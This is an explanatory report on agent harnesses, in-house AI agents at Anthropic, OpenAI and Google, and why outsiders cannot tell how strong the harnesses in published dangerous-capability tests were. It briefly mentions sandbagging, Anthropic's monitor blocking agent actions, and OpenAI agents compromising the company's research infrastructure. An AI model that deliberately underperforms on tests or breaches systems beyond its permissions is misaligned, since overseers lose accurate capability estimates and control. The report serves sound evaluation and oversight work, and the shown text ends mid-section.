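# In-house agents at AI developers and whether outsiders can check the strength of evaluation harnesses

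## What is an evaluation harness, and why do in-house agents matter to it?

The companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and publish the results, usually when they release a model. They also use their models internally to write software and run research. In both settings the model acts through other software, called a harness, and the same model can do much more with one harness than with another. A published result therefore describes a model together with the harness the testers chose. Outsiders can seldom find out whether that harness was as good as the ones the company's own staff use.

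### Model, harness and agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It retains nothing between calls, and it cannot open a file or run a program. It can only write a request for another program to do so. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, defines an agent as engineers commonly do, as a model plus a harness.

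A small repair job shows what each part contributes. Suppose a website lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty, and its owner asks a model to fix this. (The example adapts one in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.) With a bare prompt, the owner pastes in the function that checks passwords, and the model replies once with a corrected version. If the fault is in another file, the model cannot find it. If the new version rejects an empty password but still accepts a missing one, the model does not find out about the mistake, and the attempt fails.

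In a harness, the same model receives the task along with a list of tools for reading files, editing them and running the project's tests. When the model calls the reading tool on the login folder, the harness adds the files' contents to the next prompt. The model then proposes an edit. The harness saves it, runs the tests and returns an error message showing that missing passwords still get through, and the model tries again. A file of notes records what the agent has already tried, and the harness includes it in the prompt at each step. If the agent gets stuck, the harness can discard the attempt and start again. The run ends when the tests pass or the budget of time or money runs out.

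Retries alone can make a model much more likely to succeed. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries. The agent can use that success only if something separates it from the failures, as the test runner does here. The parts of a harness strengthen one another, so a tester who leaves one out may lose more performance than that part would add by itself.

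*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides a harness into eight components. Four shape what the agent can do: planning, memory and context, tools, and standing instructions. Two others restrict the agent. A sandbox isolates it from other files, machines and networks, and permissions determine which actions it may take without asking. Of the remaining two, one covers checking and logging, and the other covers retries, checkpoints and timeouts. The restrictions also affect the strength of a test, because an agent in a tight sandbox can do less damage but may lack things it needs for the task.

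The harness does not include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the system the agent works on. Gertler and colleagues note that developers train models with particular harnesses, so the boundary is not perfectly sharp. A model may do best in the harness its developer trained it with, which an outside tester may not have.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. Many engineers call a harness a "scaffold", and some use that word only for the instructions and tool descriptions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces an older sense of "harness" to the test harness of software engineering and the evaluation suites of machine learning. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records the attempts and grades them, from the agent harness, which lets the model act. A test of an agent needs both. Bad grading can make a result unreliable, but how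 fully a test draws out the model's abilities depends on the agent harness. In recent writing on agents, "harness" usually means the agent harness.

### What a failed test proves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as mounting a serious cyberattack or automating AI research. Evaluators can rarely test the harmful act itself. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes a procedure in which they identify a way AI could cause harm, work out which lesser abilities would appear first, design "proxy tasks" for those abilities, and try to get the model to do them.

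*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from computer security, in which the harm is a model helping someone with no security training to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, which involve recovering a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. Evaluators first estimate how well people at different skill levels do on these exercises. If the model does not raise a novice's performance to the next level, and the exercises are a fair proxy for real attacks, the developer may conclude that the model cannot give such help.

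That conclusion is an inability claim, which says that a model is safe from causing a particular harm because it cannot do so even with every safeguard switched off. A developer may make such claims in a system card, which reports its tests of a model and is usually published at release, or in a risk report, which periodically assesses the risks of its models, including those it uses internally. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety arguments would rest on inability, and that developers would need other arguments once models crossed the dangerous thresholds. When a developer concedes that a model has an ability, its argument shifts to safeguards, so the strength of the harness matters most for the abilities that developers still report as absent.

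Success in these tests is stronger evidence about an agent's ability than failure. An agent that breaks into the test system by legitimate means has shown that it can break into such a system, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability. The task may be faulty, and Anthropic warns that a broken task is the usual cause when a frontier model scores zero over many trials. The model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely in the models of 2024. Or the testers may have given a capable model poor tools, a clumsy prompt or too few attempts.

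Testers try to rule out this last explanation through elicitation, which means bringing out the best performance the model can give. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to plan, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. Goemans and colleagues add fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Much of this work consists of building a better harness.

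A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the harness is better. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a model has a certain ability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If *f* is the probability that a model with the ability would also fail, then after a failure the assessor should put the probability that the model lacks the ability at 1/(1 + *f*). If the harness is so good that a capable model would fail only one time in twenty, that probability is about 95 percent. If the harness is so poor that a capable model would fail eight times in ten, it is about 56 percent, barely above the initial 50 percent. The published score is zero in both cases, so a reader needs some idea of *f*, and therefore of the harness, to interpret it.

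How much effort evaluators should put into elicitation depends on the danger. Goemans and colleagues accept modest elicitation when the concern is an unskilled attacker, but ask for state-of-the-art elicitation when it is a sophisticated one. This means repeatedly working on prompts, training and the harness until further rounds bring little improvement. They advise evaluators to watch public leaderboards for better techniques, but concede that leaderboards always give an imperfect picture and that some actors have reasons to keep their improvements private. An AI company with a better harness than its rivals has such a reason. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin, but this helps only if the hidden improvement is smaller than the margin.

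Similarly, *Safety Cases* (2024) says that inability arguments require testers who are roughly as good as the model's users at finding ways to cause harm with it. Those users include the developer's own engineers, who are probably the most practised. The standard is easier to state for risks that arise inside the company, because the relevant harness is whichever one the model runs through there.

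### From internal use to in-house agents

Most developers' safety policies have focused on public release. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that waiting until then to test a model is too late. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared testing before release to crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful model can do harm before release if thieves steal it, employees misuse it, or it pursues unintended goals while working inside the company. METR wanted tests before release to continue, but asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked them to be open about how they manage unreleased models, though it accepted that security sometimes requires secrecy.

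In April 2025 Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which defined internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Its main concerns were that a model secretly pursuing its own aims might gain influence over the research that produces its successors, and that a company might amass great power without anyone outside noticing. The paper recommended, among other things, that safety policies explicitly cover internal use and that companies share system cards for internal systems with selected staff and government agencies.

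METR's post is about models, whereas Stix and colleagues wrote about "systems", a term that includes prompts and databases as well as weights, because these strongly affect what a model can do. They also listed powers that a company might give a system it uses internally, such as access to large amounts of computing power or permission to change the company's code. They acknowledged that this part was largely speculative, because no public evidence existed on the tools and permissions of internal systems. Their subject is close to an "in-house agent", meaning a model with its harness that a developer uses internally and has not released in that form, though the model itself may well be on sale to the public.

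The difficulty for anyone reading a published test result can be put in four steps:

1. What a test shows about a model depends on the harness.
2. A developer has a strong practical reason to build good harnesses for its own work.
3. Outsiders can test a product that the developer ships, but they cannot test an agent that it keeps in-house.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the harness in a published test was as good as the best one inside the company.

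Comparisons of one model in several harnesses support this dependence, though its size varies widely from task to task. Developers' practical reasons for improving their in-house agents are partly financial. As Stix and colleagues point out, researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so an agent that can do part of it is worth a great deal to the company. Working habits are another reason. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises teams to build an agent that can work on its own code before they start formal evaluation. Engineers who use an agent all day notice its faults and can fix them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that internal users may be able to rewrite an agent's instructions and connect it to other company systems, and that no release schedule slows these changes.

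A developer's motive to build good harnesses does not prove that the people who run its safety tests used worse ones. They may borrow the engineers' harness, or a shipped product may contain most of its useful features. Anthropic, for instance, built a harness for long-running work from the core parts of Claude Code, its commercial coding agent. A harness that suits everyday programming may also add nothing to a test on biology. Outsiders therefore have reason to doubt that they can tell whether a published test was weak, but not to assume that it was.

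Kwon and Casper note that when a company ships a product, users report faults, researchers probe it and competitors study it, but internal use produces none of this feedback. Outside evaluators have somewhat more access than the public. Still, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have typically tested versions of a model through an API, which lets their own software send the model requests, without access to the developer's live internal systems. Evaluators who work this way will often have to supply the harness. When they do, the results show what the model can do with the evaluator's tools, but not what it can do with the developer's.

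### Harness gap and paired test

The quantity that outsiders lack is the harness gap. Write *S*(*m*, *h*) for the score of model *m* through harness *h* on a fixed set of tasks. The gap is then

*S*(*m*, strongest in-house harness) − *S*(*m*, harness in the published test).

The gap between results from the testers' harness and the in-house harness can be zero, or negative if the testers tuned their harness to the tasks more carefully than the engineers did. It also changes over time, because the published score stays fixed while the in-house harness improves. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses a broader term, "elicitation gap", for the shortfall that weak elicitation of any kind can cause. It argues that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the performance is a claim about only one test configuration.

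The direct way to measure a harness gap is a paired test, which runs the same model on the same tasks with the same budget through both harnesses. Gertler and colleagues caution that a well-known comparison of two coding harnesses did not match the computing power each one used, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from design and how much from computing power. Even with equal budgets, a test that stops after an hour would miss a strong harness's advantage if that advantage lies in keeping an agent productive for days, which is a reason to repeat the test at several budgets.

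Running a paired test requires both harnesses, which ordinarily only the developer's own staff have. Outsiders could learn about the gap through disclosure, in which the developer tells the public, a regulator or an evaluator about its harnesses. They could also rely on an attestation, a formal statement by a person or a technical device that a claim about a harness or a test is true. Or the developer could admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's and who might run the paired test.

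## What agents do developers use only in-house?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published figures about the agents their staff use, and Google has explained in detail how one of its agents works. Most of the figures measure how much work the agents do, and readers can learn much less from them about the harnesses.

### Model, harness and surroundings

An in-house agent can differ in three ways from anything available outside the company. Its model may be unreleased. Its harness may be private even though the model is on sale. And it may work in surroundings that no customer has, with access to the company's code and data, a very large supply of computing power, many other agents running alongside it, and expert staff who step in when it gets stuck. (A harness limits what a single run may spend. How much the company spends on all its runs together is part of the surroundings.)

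If only the model is private, outsiders can start testing once the company releases it. If the harness is private, outsiders who buy access to the model can still get worse results than staff do. The agent's surroundings are the hardest to share, because a company is unlikely to hand out its codebase or computing clusters, though it can describe them.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment without Stix and colleagues' condition that only the developer can use the system. It counts any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, because a model sold to the public may also do safety-critical work for its developer. This definition covers cases in which only the harness or the surroundings are private,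 as in several of the known examples.

| In-house agent | Model | Harness | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview at Anthropic, before April 2026 | Private | Not known | Private |
| Anthropic's main agent platform, August 2026 | Claude, possibly including unreleased versions | Private, apart from its monitoring | Private, apart from the number of agents |
| OpenAI's research agents, August 2026 | Not named | Partly public, since staff use Codex | Private, apart from spending, running time and how often staff step in |
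| AlphaEvolve at Google, before May 2025 | Available outside by the time of the paper | Private | Private |
| AlphaEvolve at Google, 2026 | Gemini, version not stated | Mostly public | Private, apart from some examples |

### Anthropic's unreleased model and its agent platform

Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a private model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's benchmark scores. Staff had already had access for at least six weeks, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies that must report on internal use under rules in California, New York and the EU. That means staff had it by about 24 February. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that staff used the model widely during the later stages of its development.

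Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos Preview before releasing it, so the model's abilities were secret only temporarily. The dates and extent of use don't show which tools staff gave the model, how its harness kept track of long tasks or how much computing power they allowed it.

Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, questions what this figure means. Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly fortyfold to double the overall pace of AI progress. The post's rough guess is that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. On that estimate, a true fourfold speed-up would already have had a large effect on progress, so either the speed-up was smaller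 than it sounds or Anthropic underestimated its consequences. Outsiders also can't learn much about the harness from the figure, because it combines the model's ability with the quality of the tools and the skill of the people using them.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time in August on its most-used internal platform, as Raj notes in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic also rated its research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than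 90 percent at AL3 or above. It placed none of the areas it measured at AL5.

Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index is therefore Anthropic's assessment of its own work, and outsiders cannot read the documents behind it. It measures how people and agents divide the work, and the share that agents lead could rise because the model improved, the harness improved or staff chose to delegate different tasks. "Claude" is also a family of models, and here the name may include some that are not on sale. Anthropic does have such models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that it later gave METR benchmark scores for some of them.

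Anthropic did describe one part of the platform's harness, the monitoring. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reviews actions afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. A published test may run without such monitors, but they block so few actions that they probably reduce the agents' performance only slightly.

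These figures were only weeks old when Anthropic published them, but the press accounts don't give the date the platform came into use. They also don't cover its tools, its handling of context (the text the model can see at each step) or the budget for a run. If the billion decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made about one decision every 80 seconds around the clock. The figures could equally describe a few agents working on one problem for weeks or a constant succession of short jobs, which would need very different harnesses.

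Human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic because Claude was producing so much code, according to *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, The Next Web's article about an earlier Anthropic paper, *When AI builds itself*. Review catches errors before they do damage, so the finished work reflects the reviewers' skill as well as the agent's.

### OpenAI's research agents

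OpenAI has published more about how often staff step in. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, the company announced that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern". It means by this a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an agent to classify which tasks had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. (The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need.)

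Outsiders who ran the same agent without help might therefore see it fail where OpenAI's researchers see it succeed. The number of such failures is uncertain, because the agent might have recovered from some of its difficulties alone, and an intervention could be anything from a short hint to a substantial correction.

The post also gives an idea of how much computing power staff can use. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The heavy users matter more for the harness gap, which depends on the strongest harness in use. But a day's usage covers many tasks, so an evaluator cannot use these figures to set a budget for one test.

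Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That is about 25 hours of running time, roughly equal to one agent running day and night for each full-time member of staff. Until June, the agents' total was lower than the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time is also a weak measure of output, since an agent that repeats a failed step for hours adds to the total.

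In January, the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. Technical help and experiment monitoring then grew, while high-level planning remained a very small part of their work. Researchers told OpenAI that agents were especially good at solving problems with its internal research infrastructure. Fewer people now ask for help in one of the main support channels, and one team has stopped its help sessions. An agent presumably needs access to OpenAI's own systems to be useful in this way, which an outside test of the same model would not include.

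At least part of the harness is public, because the researchers use Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding agent. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. But the September post does not describe the tools researchers connect to their agents or how the agents manage context. OpenAI warns that its figures cover most but not all agent use, because researchers' tools and systems change so quickly. The figures may therefore omit the newest in-house tools.

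Security measures can also make an in-house system less capable for a time. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with significant new restrictions. On 7 August it confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. A comparison between a published test and in-house use should therefore give the date of each. OpenAI published its mid-August figures within about three weeks, but readers also learned then of changes in researchers' work that had been under way since January.

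### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a rare in-house harness that its developer has described part by part. The Google DeepMind paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 16 May 2025) presents it as an agent that improves computer programs by repeatedly changing them and testing the results. The version in the paper ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which were already available outside Google, so only the harness and its surroundings were private at that point.

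The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluation function *h*. For any program *x*, *h*(*x*) is a list of scores, with higher scores being better. The harness then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a "parent" program from a database of earlier attempts, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers. The model can also suggest instructions for its own prompts, and the harness develops these in a separate database.
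3. A model proposes changes as passages of code to find and replace. Flash is faster and produces many proposals, while Pro contributes fewer but better ones.
4. The harness applies the changes, which creates a "child" program.
5. It runs *h* on the child. The user can arrange easy tests before hard ones, so that weak programs drop out early. The paper considers it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing time on evaluating one program, spread over many machines.
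6. It stores the child and its scores in the database, which keeps a variety of good programs so that the search does not settle on one approach too soon.

Google used an early version to improve how it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine with spare processors but no free memory cannot take another job, so its processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing a machine. Let *c* be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and let *m* be the same ratio for memory. The machine's score is

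−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up the same proportion of each resource. The other terms favour machines with plenty of spare capacity. Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide, a figure Google measured itself after putting the formula into use.

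AlphaEvolve could find this formula because Google could score each attempt using a simulator of its data centres and records of past workloads. An outsider with an exact copy of the harness would have neither the simulator nor the records. The same applies to AlphaEvolve's work on the code that trains Gemini, where it tested its proposals on Google's own chips. Google says AlphaEvolve made one important type of calculation 23 percent faster on average, cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, and replaced months of engineering with days of automated experiments.

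These improvements were already running inside Google when the paper came out, so the harness must have been in use for some time. But the paper's account of the data-centre work gives no date for the early version or the rollout.

### What the parts of AlphaEvolve contribute

Novikov and colleagues also tested versions of AlphaEvolve, each with one part removed, on two mathematical problems. One was finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and the other was the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In one version, the harness gave the model the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier attempts. Another version left out the background information.

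The researchers tried three further versions on the matrix problem. One did not let the model develop its own instructions. Another allowed changes to only one part of the file, the loss function, which is the formula the evolving program minimises. The last used only a small model. The researchers ran each version three times and plotted its score against the share of the computing budget it had used. They found that every part brought a significant improvement.

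The most useful comparison for evaluators is with the version that always started from the same program, which amounts to independent retries. The full harness did better with the same computing budget because it could build on attempts that had scored well. A tester who allows a model many separate attempts may therefore still underestimate it, at least on tasks where software can score partial progress.

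Google's own researchers ran these tests, on only two problems, and presented the results as curves. They removed one part at a time, so the tests cannot show how much the parts depend on one another. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source harness of the same type, offers some evidence on this. In a test of packing 32 circles into a square, only its complete version beat AlphaEvolve's published result. With 26 circles, a simple version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the complete one.

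CodeEvolve also shows how well outsiders can do once a developer has described its harness. Its best total for the radii of the 32 circles was 2.93956, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. It did worse than AlphaEvolve at fitting 12 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve had reduced the outer hexagon's side from the previous record of 4.000 to 3.942, but CodeEvolve only reached about 4.000. The two systems used different models, so these results do not isolate the effect of the harness.

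The paper's comparison of AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, suggests that a weak harness can hide the difference between two models as well as lower the score of each. FunSearch could change only a single short function, and it needed millions of model outputs, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Novikov and colleagues also report that FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve does better with stronger ones.

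### From in-house tool to product

Even with these details of the harness, it is hard to tell how much of AlphaEvolve's success came from the people using it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on its use in mathematics, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. For the original paper, the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested many of the open problems and advised on how to present them to the system. On some of the matrix problems, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. A description of the software leaves out this work, and an evaluator with a week to prepare a test could not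 repeat it.

A year after the paper, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (7 May 2026) described the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next generation of AI chips. It also announced that Google was bringing AlphaEvolve to businesses through Google Cloud. The service includes the models, the program database, the prompt sampler and the software that connects them, while customers are responsible for the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. Customers can choose the mix of models and whether each prompt includes the whole program, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* says the service varies the core instructions internally.

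Outside evaluators can therefore pay to use most of a harness that was once entirely in-house. They would still lack Google's simulators, workload records and chip designs, and Google's own teams may be using a newer version than the one it sells.

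## How much can a harness change what a test shows?

Google removed parts of one harness in its tests on AlphaEvolve. Other researchers have run a single model in several complete harnesses, mostly on public benchmarks of programming, scientific work and web research. The differences in score range from too small to measure to more than 35 percentage points, and the same change of harness can raise one model's score and lower another's.

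### One model in several harnesses

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Princeton-based project of the same name, reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. On two of the benchmarks, it compares a harness made for that benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so part of the specialised harness's advantage may come from heavier use of the model.

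CORE-Agent, the project's specialised harness for CORE-Bench, later proved a poor match for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The leaderboard's team had published a score of 42 percent for the model. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that it did far better in Claude Code. The team checked his results and published them in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

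| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than the model it replaced when run in CORE-Agent, but nearly twice as high as that model when run in Claude Code. The change of harness raised the number of tasks Opus 4.5 solved from 19 to 35 out of 45. Higher spending does not explain the improvement, since the cost was $169 with CORE-Agent and $87 with Claude Code, according to the leaderboard pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*.

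The team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have trained its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. The team also found grading errors in nine tasks. After they fixed the grading of eight tasks and dropped the ninth, the score with Claude Code rose from 78 to 95 percent. The errors had gone unnoticed partly because earlier agents rarely got far enough to produce a correct answer in an unexpected form.

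*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that, on a corrected version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points higher in the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex than in CORE-Agent. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so a tester who had tried that harness only with Opus 4.6 would have had no reason to suspect that another model could score much higher in a different one.

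Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data, which by then covered 18 models. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general-purpose harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of algorithmic progress. They also found that price and benchmark together accounted for about 52 percent of the variation in scores, and that adding which harness was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used.

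That last result supports the claim that harnesses vary a great deal in quality, but not a general claim that they matter more than models. Most of the specialised harnesses appear on only one benchmark and may not suit any others, and the analysis compares them all with a single general-purpose harness. Gundlach and colleagues had Claude Opus analyse the data under their guidance, and they call the analysis a first pass.

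A more controlled comparison comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, who registered predictions before collecting the data. GAIA is a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 139 questions in three harnesses:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action.
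- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plans in one role, carries out the steps in another and reviews progress in a third.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent in the ReAct harness and 84 percent in the Planner-Actor-Rater harness. This 28-point gap excludes runs that a fault in Anthropic's API spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap between the model's best and worst harness is 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 on the same questions was 6 points.

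Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest model had the largest gap. Starace also predicted that planning first would help most on tasks with documents attached. Of ten combinations of model and difficulty, one supported this and four showed the opposite, and the supporting result disappeared once Starace excluded the spoiled runs. The test was weak, since only 16 questions had documents and two of the models already solved all the harder ones in ReAct. Still, the prediction was plausible and the results did not confirm it, so evaluators cannot safely pick a harness by reasoning about the task and have to try several.

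The 28-point gap reflects differences in tools as well as in the order of planning and acting, because ReAct had a different web tool from the other harnesses and no text editor. Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning switched off to save money. People who want the best performance usually leave it on, and the gap may be different when they do.

*OS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can move software from one operating system to another, also found that the best harness depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 10 of the Linux tasks with the SWE-agent harness and 21 with OpenHands. But SWE-agent was the best harness for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Claude Code was the best for two of OpenAI's models.

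### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

A harness also sets limits on how long a run may last and how many answers the model may submit. A paired test gives both harnesses the same limits, but an in-house agent's limits may be much higher than the published test's, and that difference is part of the harness gap.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute measured the effect of budgets separately. They used one simple harness and raised the limit on tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. When a run grew too long for the model's context, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary, a technique called compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. The table gives the average gain across six models from raising the usual limit on each of the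 five main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

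The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because testers already use large budgets on them. HealthBench scores hardly changed even though the limit was more than 600 times higher. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

For dangerous capabilities, the results on computer security matter most. The Institute had tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises with up to 50 million tokens a run, and all ten were still improving at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if its score is rising by at least one point for every tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Even these generous limits were too low to measure how well most of the models could do.

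Letting a model answer again raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points from the first answer to the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about 25 points when the harness gave feedback on whether each answer was right, and about 9 when it did not. A run gets credit if any of its answers is correct, so the scores overstate how well the model performs for a user who can't tell which answer is correct. Someone trying to break into a computer usually can tell, because the attack either works or fails.

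Newer models also made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. If testers keep the same budget from year to year, their results may fall further below what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on any benchmark, and regard their results as a lower bound on what more tailored elicitation could achieve.

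### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

One of the largest differences on record involves a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize. The benchmark puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the agent has to experiment, learn how each game works and then win. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players, who can solve all the games.

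An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the benchmark although it could finish commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the problem to ARC Prize's official harness. The model reasons privately before each move, and the harness discarded this reasoning after the move. At each turn the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages whenever the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost access to its earlier moves as well.

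OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning from turn to turn and using compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many tokens. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and customers can use them through its API.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on a set of games it keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness compacts long conversations and preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, though ARC Prize cannot read that reasoning. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

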